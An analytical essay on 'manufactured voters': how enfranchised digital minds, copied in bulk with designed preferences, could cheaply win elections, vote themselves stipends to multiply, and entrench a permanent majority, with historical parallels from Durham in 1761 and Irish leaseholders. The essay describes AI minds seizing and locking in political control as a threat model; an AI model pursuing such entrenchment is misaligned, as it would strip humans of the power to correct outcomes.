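# Manufacturing Voters: Digital Minds Created and Designed for Political Power

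## Digital minds and the principle of one person, one vote

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and that may matter morally for its own sake. It might be an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a whole brain emulation, which is a program that mimics a person's brain closely enough to think as that person did. Each running copy of a program is called an instance, and one program can have thousands of instances at once. No digital mind votes in a public election today. If the law ever gave such minds the right to vote, anyone able to pay for the computers might gain votes by creating many minds with chosen political views.

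A manufactured voter is someone whom another party created, moved or admitted to the electorate in order to gain their vote. Even before the technology for digital minds, landlords, governments and religious movements created, moved or raised voters in the hope of winning power.

Any case for letting a digital mind vote begins with its moral status. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the standard definition, on which an entity has moral status if it or its interests matter morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. Most people think dogs have moral status, yet dogs do not vote, so a claim to the right to vote needs something more, usually the capacities that make a human adult a person.

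Philosophers and scientists dispute whether any present AI system has even the lower standing. Bostrom and Shulman find considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. They add that, on many popular accounts, some existing systems could have a little of each. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system could be a person without any conscious experience, but they doubt that any current system is a person.

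### Copying and reproduction

A human takes nine months to be born and, in most countries, another eighteen years to reach voting age. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software can avoid both delays. Given the hardware, a copy of a mature mind is mature as soon as it starts running. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If a thousand digital minds doubled in number every month, there would be more than a billion after twenty months. Hardware would probably run short before then, and Shulman and Bostrom expect growth to continue only until some other constraint stops it.

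A digital mind also needs no food or housing, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that supporting one will come to cost much less than supporting a human body. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the same energy would support 120 times as much digital life as human life.

The most important political difference between copying a mind and having children may be that copies are exact. Children resemble their parents loosely and often vote against them, while a copied mind starts with the original's beliefs, habits and loyalties. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying an AI with "non-indexical" goals, which do not depend on who holds them, gives a population of identically motivated agents. Two copies that each want to be mayor are rivals because their goal is indexical, but they would be allies if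 they both wanted the Green candidate to be mayor. Many political preferences are non-indexical, so they would survive copying well.

### What experts forecast in 2025

How soon this might matter is uncertain. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Their definition was narrower than the one above. A digital mind had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a typical human's capacity to fare well or badly.

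The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist by 2025 was 4.5%. The figure rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, reached even odds for 2050, and stood at 65% for the end of the century.

Caviola and Saad also asked how fast the "welfare capacity" of digital minds, their total capacity to benefit or suffer, would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040.

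| Combined welfare capacity equal to that of | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean, leaving out answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The gap between the columns comes from a minority who expected very slow growth. Welfare capacity also differs from the number of minds, since one mind might have far more of it than a person. But most participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, which suggests they were thinking of very large numbers of minds.

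These forecasts deserve some caution because Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups, professional networks and authors already interested in the subject. They warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The answers for 2040 are consistent with that bias, with a median of 50.5% among researchers on digital minds and 15% among the professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. However, Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues in which AI researchers and members of the American public both gave even odds of AI with subjective experience by 2050, the same year as in the smaller sample.

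Digital minds seem likely to exist before they get the vote, and a large population of them could go without it for some time. Participants mostly expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim subjective experience or to ask for legal protection or civil rights, but they expected public support for full civil rights to stay limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) nevertheless lists the rights of digital beings among the issues for which institutional design should start early, because AI may speed up technical change far more than it speeds up legislatures.

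### Control over numbers and control over preferences

A maker of digital minds could control both how many voters there are and what they want. A designed preference is one the maker deliberately gave a mind before or while creating it.

A maker's electoral gain from adding voters depends on both their number and their loyalty. If a maker adds *m* voters to a two-party election, and a share *q* of them supports the maker's party while the rest support its rival, the party gains *mq* votes and the rival gains *m*(1 − *q*). The party therefore improves its margin over the rival by *m*(2*q* − 1) votes. Suppose the rival leads by one million votes. If the new voters split evenly, the expected gain is zero, however many there are. To win, the maker's party needs more than ten million new voters if 55% of them support it, more than two million if 75% do, and more than one million if all do.

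Someone who can add voters but can't control how they vote may end up helping an opponent. Control over preferences alone is more useful, since winning over a rival's supporter moves the margin by two votes, but the number of voters to persuade is limited, and opponents can talk to the same people. A maker who controls both the number of new voters and their preferences is limited only by budget, and no one else gets a chance to change the new voters' minds.

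Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. A maker whose digital voters won one election could then use public money to create more of them.

### Why each person has one vote

Defenders of equal voting usually give three reasons, all of which depend on facts about human beings that nobody has had much cause to question.

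One reason to give each person a vote is to protect their interests, because governments look after people who can remove them and easily neglect everyone else. This argument assumes that voters' interests are their own and existed before anyone wanted their votes. If someone created a thousand digital minds with a passion for lower taxes on data centres, their votes would protect their maker. Yet those minds might also have interests that the maker did not care about, such as not being switched off, and these would have little protection without votes. Simply excluding digital minds from elections therefore has a moral drawback if they have moral status.

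Equal votes also express equal standing, since no citizen's say counts for more than another's. They can do this only if it is clear where one citizen stops and the next begins. They do it badly if one citizen can create a thousand loyal voters and a neighbour cannot, even though each of the thousand has one equal vote.

The third reason is that many people together judge better than one. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this a mathematical form in 1785. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right about some question, and the voters judge independently, then a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time. Exact copies of one mind don't judge independently. If 102 copies of one further voter join, they all vote the same way and outvote everyone else, so the majority is right only as often as that one voter, 60% of the time.

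These arguments rest on three facts about human voters: officials can count them, new ones arrive slowly, and nobody can make them to order. A human electorate changes over decades, which gives every party time to court new voters. Children also learn from teachers, friends and newspapers that their parents did not choose. The law professor Ryan Calo made a similar point about American law in The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017). "There's a physical, biological set of understandings that permeate the Constitution," he said, giving the example that every person has both a vote and a right to reproduce. He then asked what should happen if an AI could produce ten million versions of itself every second.

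### From copied minds to "voting-clones"

An early public discussion took place in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Ideas wanted*, a post written for a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers what would become of democracy in a world of "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's word for emulated human minds. It listed claimed merits of democracy, including one equal vote for each person, the alignment of rulers' interests with those of the ruled, and competition between governing ideas, and asked which of these could survive the copying of minds.

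The informal replies contained much of the later debate. One reader proposed dividing a person's voting power among their copies, so that the total never grew. Another suggested making copies wait before they could vote, as children do, and a third noted that this would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again just afterwards. But a maker could design copies that never drifted from the original, however long they waited. Another commenter argued that if every instance got a vote, the state would have to restrict copying severely, which would probably lead to a mass of unlicensed copies with no rights, or an underground that the police hunted down.

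Shulman and Bostrom, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned the worry into an argument about fairness. They start from the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they were created. They therefore test any rule that disadvantages digital minds by asking whether it would be acceptable for humans with the same abilities. They imagine people who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit reproduction, since otherwise the cost of supporting the children would ruin any welfare system.

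Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change so that victory did not go to whoever was "willing and able to afford to create the largest number of voting-clones". For example, the creator might have to share one vote with the copies. If such a rule would be acceptable for humans who could copy themselves, it may also be acceptable for digital minds who can.

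The argument's strength is that it applies to any being that can copy itself, digital or not, so it avoids treating machines as a lower caste. Its weakness is the step from prediction to justification. Societies would probably restrict self-copying humans, but this does not show that they would be right to do so, which is why Shulman and Bostrom keep the conclusion conditional.

Bostrom and Shulman put this more bluntly in their later list of propositions, writing that when makers can turn out huge numbers of minds that will reliably back whatever cause they choose, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They offer the whole list tentatively, but this claim follows fairly directly from the arithmetic, provided that the minds have votes and that a society wants to prevent its elections from being bought. Reliability matters a lot here, because if designed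 preferences tend to wear off, *q* falls back towards one half and the threat shrinks.

The two remedies may also have to be used together. Someone will break a law against mass copying, and the resulting minds may have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such copies might be given less political power than otherwise similar minds, even if their moral status is the same, to remove the motive for creating them.

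### How many votes for a mind that can split?

Every rule so far requires that someone can count the minds, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt. They base their idea of a person on the American philosopher John Rawls's account of a citizen as someone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system with both capacities would be a person and entitled in principle to political rights. It would also be a very odd person, because it could split into any number of identical duplicates, merge them back into one agent, and restore itself from an old saved state, and it might never die.

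They point out that "one person, one vote" presupposes persons who are separate and easy to count, each living in one more or less continuous body. Suppose a mind is one instance on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday, which is polling day, and one again on Wednesday. Counting instances on polling day gives it a thousand votes and encourages cheating. Counting by origin gives it one vote, which seems right for that week but unfair if the thousand never merge, live apart for twenty years and come to disagree about everything. Counting only copies that have grown different enough requires a threshold, and a reader of the 2013 post remarked that a maker could easily engineer the required difference.

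A closer look at the machinery would not obviously settle this question either. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Caviola and Saad considered giving their participants a rule for telling one digital mind from another but decided against it, partly because they could not find a suitable rule.

The reasons for equal voting don't settle how many votes two instances of the same program should get either, because they lead to different conclusions. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, two instances have twice as much at stake, and the argument that votes protect people's interests favours two votes. The argument that voting pools people's judgement favours one, since the second instance knows nothing that the first does not. The argument from equal standing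 gives no answer until someone decides whether the instances are one person or two.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes such an entity should have in a fair election, but they do not give a number. They reject giving artificial persons the same package of rights as humans, because those rights were designed for beings without their strange abilities. But they also deny that being difficult to count would disqualify anyone. In their view, these abilities affect what an artificial person can fairly claim from a society, but do not cancel its standing to make a claim.

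## What it would cost to create a digital majority

The cost of winning an election by creating digital voters depends on how many more votes the maker's party needs and how much each new voter costs. Nobody has sold a digital mind, so any price for one is an assumption. Simple assumptions are still useful because they make it easy to see which ones matter most.

### A first estimate

Suppose that two parties compete in a single national vote, that *H* humans take part, and that a share *s* of them, less than half, supports the maker's party. That party trails its rival by (1 − *s*)*H* − *sH* = (1 − 2*s*)*H* votes. If every digital mind may vote and votes as its maker intended, and no human changes sides in response, the maker needs more than (1 − 2*s*)*H* new voters to win. If *H* is 150 million, roughly the turnout in an American presidential election, and *s* is 40%, that means just over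 30 million.

Each vote costs *k* + *rT*, where *k* is the cost of creating a mind, *r* is the cost of running it for a year, and *T* is the qualifying period, the number of years a person must have lived in a place or held a status before they can legally vote. If copying a mind costs nothing, running it costs $1,000 a year, and the qualifying period is one year, then each vote costs $1,000 and the majority costs $30 billion. Designing the original mind would cost extra, but a design budget of $3 billion, spread over all the copies, would add only $100 to each vote.

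A party's popularity affects the cost less than one might expect. A party with 49% of the human vote would need 3 million digital voters, which would cost $3 billion. A party with no human supporters would need 150 million, which would cost $150 billion, only five times the $30 billion needed by a party with 40%.

Real elections may also be cheaper to win than a single national vote. In 2024 Donald Trump carried Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by a combined 230,000 votes or so, and he would have lost the presidency without them. If digital minds could register in whichever state housed their computers, about 230,000 of them, divided among those three states and voting for his opponent, would have reversed the result. At $1,000 each, they would have cost about $230 million.

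### How fast the price might fall

The assumed $1,000 is far below what the most capable AI systems cost to run today. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, counts one nonstop session of a leading model as one agent and estimates that a fifth of the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could bring in at least $2.6 trillion a year at current prices. Even if those chips ran as many agents as the study's highest estimate, each agent would cost its users nearly $80,000 a year, or about $2.3 trillion for 30 million agents. Such an agent may not be a mind at all, and a digital mind might need more or less computing power, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

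But AI is quickly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, also for Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of fivefold to tenfold a year. If the price of running a mind fell at these rates, the $30 billion bill would shrink as follows.

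| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $2.3 billion | $178 million | $14 million |
| 10-fold | $3 billion | $300 million | $30 million |
| 5-fold | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $240 million |

These estimates are for the price of test scores, though, and the price of a digital mind may not follow them. Developers cut the cost of a score partly by training small models to match larger ones, and a small model that passes the same exam may lack whatever gave the large one a claim to vote. An emulated brain could not be shrunk this way and still be an emulation of that brain, so it would get cheaper only as chips and emulation software improved. But if the law gave the vote to any system that passed a test of ability, makers would build the cheapest system that could pass, and the price of a score would be a fairly good guide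 to the cost of a voter.

Costs also fall more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance drops 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. A maker who needed the most advanced minds might therefore see costs rise.

Electricity gives another reason to distrust the lowest figures. Spending $178 million a year on 30 million voters comes to just under $6 each. If electricity costs an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the maker has no other expenses, that would continuously power a mind that uses a little less than 7 watts. A human brain uses about 20. The $14 million figure would require a mind that runs on about half a watt. As far as anyone knows, neither is physically impossible, but both would require much more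 than a cheaper way to answer exam questions.

If prices keep falling, a long qualifying period adds little to the total cost. At a constant $1,000 a year, an eighteen-year wait would cost $18,000 per voter. If the price fell fivefold every year, the wait would cost $1,000 in the first year, $200 in the second and $40 in the third, for a total of about $1,250 over the eighteen years.

### Compared with campaign spending

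Thirty billion dollars is nearly twice what candidates, parties and interest groups spent on all the American federal elections of 2024. PBS's *The cost of this election* (2024) put that total at $15.9 billion, including $5.5 billion on the presidential race. The FEC, which enforces American campaign finance law, recorded much lower spending by the candidates themselves, about $1.8 billion by those running for president and $3.7 billion by those running for Congress. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that advertisers spent more than $12 billion on the 2026 midterms, the first midterms to cost more than a presidential cycle.

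At $30 billion, a digital majority would cost more than anyone has yet spent on an election. At the prices in the table's third column, some individuals could pay for one. According to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave those groups at least $1.03 billion, which is almost six times $178 million and a little less than $1.2 billion. Large companies could already afford the full $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the AI company Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

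Campaigns pay to reach people who can ignore them, and once they have won over the easiest voters, the rest cost more. A manufactured voter needs no persuading, and the thirty-millionth costs no more than the first as long as chips are available. But a convert from the rival party is worth two new voters, so persuasion at an assumed $500 a head stays cheaper until a manufactured voter costs less than $250. The price would fall that far from $1,000 in less than a year at either the 13-fold or the fivefold rate.

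### Voters that work and voters that sleep

The estimate so far assumes that digital minds earn nothing. If each earns *w* dollars a year, the maker pays only the difference between *r* and *w*. If each mind costs $1,000 a year to run and earns $900, the cost of 30 million votes falls to $3 billion. If each earns $1,000, the votes cost the maker nothing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that owners can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. A firm that employed 30 million digital workers might therefore create a national majority without planning to.

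It is uncertain whether so many minds would find paid work. Li and Bye calculate that the top-tier agents those chips could run would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and they warn of a possible glut. Shulman and Bostrom expect that unlimited copying could push wages down until they only just cover the cost of running another mind. The owner would then make no profit but would still get the votes for free. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. But a mind that costs $1,000 a year to run would cover its cost by doing $1,000 worth of work a year, even if it couldn't replace an employee.

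A maker could also pause the minds between elections. If the qualifying period counts calendar time and the minds run only on polling day, each costs $2.74 at the original price of $1,000 a year, and all 30 million cost about $82 million. The maker would have difficulty finding enough computers, because running 30 million minds on the same day takes as many computers as running them all year, and renting that many for one day would push up the price. If voting lasted thirty days, the minds could take turns, with a million running each day.

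A law might instead require a year of running time. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through a year in under nine hours. The maker would still pay roughly $1,000, since running faster takes more hardware, but opponents would have hours of warning instead of a year.

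### If a rival builds voters too

A maker is unlikely to have the field to itself for long. Suppose that the maker spends *X*, the rival spends *Y*, and both pay the same price *c* for each vote. The maker wins if

*X* − *Y* > *c*(1 − 2*s*)*H*

The right-hand side is the cost of making up for the maker's shortfall in human support. As *c* falls, this cost shrinks towards zero, and the side with the larger budget wins whatever the humans want. The table below assumes that each side spends $30 billion, that 150 million humans vote, and that 40% of them support the maker.

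| Price of one vote | Digital votes on both sides | Human share of all votes | Extra spending the maker needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 million | 71% | $30 billion |
| $77 | 780 million | 16% | $2.3 billion |
| $5.92 | 10.1 billion | 1.5% | $178 million |

If a vote costs $1,000, the less popular side has to spend twice as much as its rival to win, but if a vote costs $5.92, it only has to spend 0.6% more. At the lower price, each human vote still counts as much as any other, but human opinion decides the result only when the two budgets are almost the same.

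Both sides pay for their voters whether they win or lose. Economists call this an all-pay auction. In the standard model, two equally matched bidders who both value the prize at *V* each spend *V*/2 on average, so together they spend the prize's entire value. Control of a national government is worth a great deal, which suggests that a race between makers could consume enormous sums and leave the balance between the parties roughly unchanged.

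Both would therefore gain from an agreement not to manufacture voters. The agreement would be hard to keep, because a small secret programme can decide an election when nobody else is manufacturing voters, and the winner may then be able to change the rules.

A race might also begin without anyone designing digital minds to win elections. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if evolution goes unregulated, whatever reproduces best in the very short run could override the values of existing governments and electorates. Digital minds that want to copy themselves, and that vote for subsidies for copying, would form a larger share of the electorate with each round of copying.

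### Stipends that pay for more copies

The maker has to pay for the digital minds only until they win their first election. The new majority could then vote to give each mind a stipend from public funds. At $1,000 a year each, 30 million minds would cost taxpayers $30 billion a year, less than half of one per cent of US federal spending.

With a larger stipend, the majority could also grow. Let *g* be the yearly stipend, and suppose that each mind spends whatever is left after its running costs on new copies and their first year of life. The population then grows each year by a fraction

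(*g* − *r*) / (*k* + *r*)

With *g* at $2,000, *r* at $1,000 and *k* at zero, the fraction is 1 and the population doubles every year. The stipends cost $60 billion in the first year. After seven years, 3.84 billion minds would receive $7.7 trillion a year, more than the American federal budget. If running costs fell fivefold in the first year and the stipend stayed at $2,000, each mind could afford five copies that year instead of one.

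Growth like this has to stop when the tax base runs out, and a far-sighted majority would stop it earlier to protect its income. Digital workers might also enlarge the economy that pays them. But the stipends can matter politically after less than seven years of growth. In the original example, where 40% of humans support the maker's party, 30 million digital voters give it a bare majority. Two doublings bring them to 120 million and give the party two-thirds of the vote, and in many countries a two-thirds majority can amend the constitution.

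A similar problem could come from an ordinary welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in a society where digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans. Rapid copying of digital minds could soon exhaust the government's funds. Equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to live. If the money went where it would do the most good, most of it would go to digital minds, because they are cheaper to support.

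A reader of *Ideas wanted* asked in 2013 what would stop someone content with the minimum from making as many copies as possible and letting the government "pay or collapse". Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon need limits on digital reproduction. A digital majority that lived on the payments would have a strong reason to vote against them.

### Why the result could be permanent

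Human majorities break up because supporters die, their children disagree with them, and coalitions quarrel over what to do with power. A digital majority might avoid most of these problems. Its members need not age, exact copies can replace any that are lost, and if their designed preferences last, a scandal or a recession will not change how they vote.

The majority would also control who can vote. Until the first victory, makers on either side can create voters. Afterwards, the winners can ban anyone else from doing so, or set a long qualifying period for new voters while keeping their own votes. Because the copies would be part of the majority, any proposal to take away their votes would need their support.

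Suppose opponents got the chance to undo the result anyway, perhaps because humans still controlled the power supply. If the digital minds have moral status, deleting 30 million of them would be mass killing, and pausing them forever would be little better. Ending their stipends could permanently shut down any that couldn't pay for their own computing, and rewriting their preferences would mean altering their minds without permission. Disenfranchising them would leave them alive, but it would take the vote from beings who had broken no law, and history gives good reason to be wary of governments that disenfranchise people who voted against them.

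A maker of digital voters would be safest in a society with strong moral principles, because people who cared nothing for digital minds could switch them off without hesitation. But such people would probably never have given those minds votes.

Permanence can also serve a good cause. Bostrom and Shulman expect that AI could make institutions extremely stable, because exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a constitution could enforce it indefinitely. They note that such minds could protect minority rights or uphold a tyranny. Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that would want to protect humans and animals after digital minds outnumbered them, and that would design their successors to want the same. This is the same method as the hostile takeover, and anyone who used it for a good purpose would have to get the purpose right at the start,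 since the voters might go on defending a policy long after its author regretted it.

### What happens to option value

This possibility bears on the option value argument, a well-known argument for preventing human extinction. Nobody knows whether the long-term future will be good or bad, but if humanity survives, later generations will probably know more than people do now and can correct their ancestors' mistakes. Extinction would make that impossible, so even someone who is quite unsure about the future can have a strong reason to want humanity to survive.

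A small example shows how much this depends on the power to make corrections. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If nobody can change its course, its expected value is zero. If later generations can recognise the bad future and replace it with one worth zero, the expected value rises to 0.5, and that increase is the option value. If there is a probability *L* that some group entrenches itself before anyone can make the correction, the option value falls to 0.5(1 − *L*), which is 0.3 when *L* is 40%.

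A permanent digital majority would raise *L*. Humanity would survive and might understand its mistakes, but it couldn't correct them without votes from the digital majority, which might not want to correct them. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, and they are particularly worried about changes that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They think society should first secure enough opportunity for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on the outcome of that reflection.

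The effect could be smaller than the example suggests. A majority designed to defend one tax law might be open-minded about everything else, and a takeover in one country would leave others free to do better. Human electorates also fail to correct mistakes, sometimes for centuries. Digital voters designed to weigh evidence carefully might preserve more option value than the humans they outvoted. But a maker who wants a guaranteed result has little reason to create voters who might change their minds.

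### Reasons for doubt

Manufacturing voters works only if digital minds can already vote. A maker can't use manufactured voters to win the law that lets them vote, and a legislature considering such a law would probably know of the danger. The risk seems greatest if digital minds get the vote before anyone expects mass copying, for example through a court ruling that covers a few thousand emulated people, or if a legislature sets limits that prove easy to evade.

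Chips could also be scarce. Li and Bye's figures imply that all the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run between 33 million and 167 million frontier agents at once. If a digital mind needs as much computing power as one of these agents, 30 million minds would take up between a fifth and nine-tenths of those chips. Li and Bye identify memory chips as the main limit on production, and slow construction of data centres could cause further delays. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building chips much faster would therefore require dramatic economic changes.

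This obstacle is weaker for minds that need less computing power. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents based on an efficient Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 30 million agents would use less than 2% of that capacity. Even with that model, the race with 10.1 billion digital voters would need more than five times as much hardware. But according to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

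Electricity is a further constraint. If each mind used half a kilowatt, running 30 million at once would take 15 gigawatts, about the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors. Nobody could build that in secret, since outsiders can already estimate the size of individual data centres, as Epoch AI did for one that Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. The new registrations would also alert opponents, because 30 million names would add a fifth to an electorate of 150 million. A one-year qualifying period would give opponents time to change the law, go to court or build voters of their own.

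People who can see a data centre can't tell how the minds inside it intend to vote. A maker might rent computers from many owners, and the minds could do ordinary jobs until the election. A smaller operation aimed at a few close states would be even harder to notice. The 230,000 digital voters who could have reversed the 2024 result would need only about 115 megawatts, on the same assumption about power.

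Another reader of *Ideas wanted* raised what may be the most serious doubt. While discussing people who pay to run their minds faster, the reader remarked that money can already buy political influence in many ways, so a new way matters only if it is cheaper. Someone with $30 billion could buy newspapers and television stations, hire lobbyists or pay for a decade of campaigns. They could even pay the other side's supporters to stay at home. Each supporter who stays home moves the margin by one vote, just as a manufactured voter does, so at $1,000 each this would also cost $30 billion. Such payments are a crime in many countries, but a country that had never faced manufactured voters might have no law against them.

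That doubt is convincing at $30 billion but much less so at $178 million. It also applies mainly to private individuals. A government that feared losing office could pay for digital voters with taxes, approve the data centres itself and shorten the qualifying period. It would also already be in charge of the electoral roll.

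## Voters created by patrons: Durham in 1761 and Ireland from 1793 to 1829

In eighteenth-century Britain and Ireland, town councils and landlords could gain more loyal voters by giving existing adults the right to vote. This right, called the franchise, depended on a legal status that councils and landlords could grant, such as membership of a town's corporation or possession of a piece of land. Durham's council did this once, on a large scale, to win a by-election. Irish landlords did it for decades, until their tenants turned against them.

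### Durham's 215 new freemen

In 1761 the city of Durham, in northern England, had two seats in the House of Commons. Its voters were mostly freemen, a status men usually gained by serving an apprenticeship in one of the city's trade companies or by being a freeman's son. Archives Hub's *Durham City Freemen's Records* notes that the freemen also jointly held a farm and grazing rights and shared the profits. Freemen did not have to live in Durham, and many lived elsewhere. The city's common council could also create honorary freemen, who did not have to be tradesmen or freemen's sons.

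Three candidates competed for the two seats at the general election that spring. The printed poll book, *The poll at the election of members to serve in Parliament*, records 705 votes for John Tempest, 546 for Henry Lambton and 526 for Ralph Gowland, from 1,050 voters. Lambton died in June, and Gowland, who had missed a seat by 20 votes, stood in the by-election against Lambton's brother John, a major-general. The poll ran from 7 to 12 December. It took place before the mayor, John Drake Bainbridge, according to the title page of a second poll book, *The poll at the election of a member to serve in Parliament*.

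After the writ for this by-election went out, the corporation admitted 215 new freemen, most of whom lived outside Durham. Gowland won, and *Freemen (Admission) Act 1763*, an encyclopedia entry on the law that followed, describes the new freemen as decisive in a total poll of about 1,500.

If the whole block of 215 votes went to Gowland, he needed only 536 of the other 1,285 to beat Lambton, who would have had 749. The corporation could therefore have defeated a candidate whom 58% of the established freemen preferred.

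The existing freemen petitioned the House of Commons, complaining that the admissions diluted their votes. A Commons committee heard the case and unseated Gowland, and Lambton took his place in 1762. Petitions were not always dependable, because politicians decided them. The Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Clare* explains that disputed elections to the Irish parliament of the same period were too often decided by which candidate had more support in the House.

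### The twelve-month rule

Parliament responded in 1763 with a general law that became known as the Durham Act. Under the Act (The Statutes Project, *3 George 3 c. 15*), nobody could vote as a freeman unless he had held the freedom for twelve months before the first day of the poll. A vote that broke this rule was void, and the voter owed £100 to whoever sued him, which gave opponents a financial reason to check. The easiest way to cheat was to backdate an admission, so anyone who did this deliberately owed £500. A candidate, his agent or any two freemen could inspect the admission books for a shilling.

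The rule did not apply to men with a right to the freedom by birth, marriage or "servitude" (apprenticeship). A corporation would have had difficulty creating voters quickly by these routes. The routes through birth and apprenticeship took years, and although marriage could be quicker, a patron would have had to arrange one for each new voter.

But the act only made patrons start earlier, without limiting how many freemen a corporation could admit. Having to start earlier was a serious obstacle at by-elections like Durham's, since nobody could know a year ahead that a member would die. General elections were easier to foresee, because no parliament could last more than seven years.

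London and Norwich were exempt, and the act did not extend to Ireland. According to a 1783 description in the Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Waterford*, the city of Waterford had 1,000 electors, half of them "foreigners", or outsiders. According to another description, from 1790, the corporation could add as many freemen as it liked.

### A lease that came with a vote

In the Irish counties, a landlord could create voters without the help of any corporation. A man could vote there if he had a freehold worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year after rent and other charges. A freehold usually means land that someone owns outright, but the law also counted a lease "for lives", which lasted until the last of the people named in it had died. A landlord could therefore turn a tenant into a voter by giving him a lease for lives, while the tenant stayed on the same farm and kept paying him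 rent.

From 1727 only Protestants could vote in Ireland, according to nidirect's *About freeholders' records*, a Northern Ireland government guide. In 1793 the Irish parliament let Catholics vote on the same terms as Protestants once they had taken an oath of allegiance, according to the summary in the Ulster Historical Foundation's *33 Geo. III, c. 21*. They still could not sit in Parliament. A landlord with mostly Catholic tenants now had many more potential voters on his estate, and he could create more by splitting farms into smaller holdings.

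The landlord could also find out how each tenant voted, because voters had to declare their votes publicly until 1872. Broderick, in *The Waterford County Election of 1826*, writes that people generally regarded the forty-shilling freeholders as their landlords' political property. A tenant who voted against his landlord's wishes risked losing his farm and his livelihood.

### How far the county electorate grew

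National figures for the years before 1793 are hard to find, and local ones are rough. ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, from a research project on eighteenth-century elections, describes many estimates of electorates in this period as "calculated guesswork". The Ulster Historical Foundation puts the electorate of County Clare at about 1,000 in the eighteenth century, 7,000 in 1801 and 10,000 in 1818. The Foundation's *County Donegal* says that county's electorate had risen from about 2,500 to about 6,000 by 1815.

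The kind of voter also changed. In Clare's 1768 election, only 57 of the 448 recorded voters were forty-shilling freeholders, and the rest had freeholds worth £10. Broderick reports an official count of 2,199 forty-shilling freeholders in County Waterford in 1825.

*County Down elections 1783–1831* (1972) estimates that Ireland had about 200,000 county voters in 1820. England and Wales, with nearly twice Ireland's population, had about 247,000 county voters in 1831.

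Landlords did not create all of these votes. Some Catholics probably had suitable leases before 1793 and only needed the law to change. Ireland's population was also growing fast. County Down had a large electorate even before Catholics could vote. Its four candidates in 1790 received a total of 11,829 votes, and since each elector could cast two, at least 5,900 people must have voted.

The timing of registrations is better evidence that landlords were manufacturing voters. An official return for Down, from *Ireland* in the digital archive DIPPAM, lists how many forty-shilling freeholders registered each year.

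| Year | New registrations in County Down |
|---|---|
| 1795 | 23 |
| 1796 | 8,199 |
| 1797 | 95 |
| 1799 | 186 |
| 1801 | 6,444 |
| 1803 | 80 |

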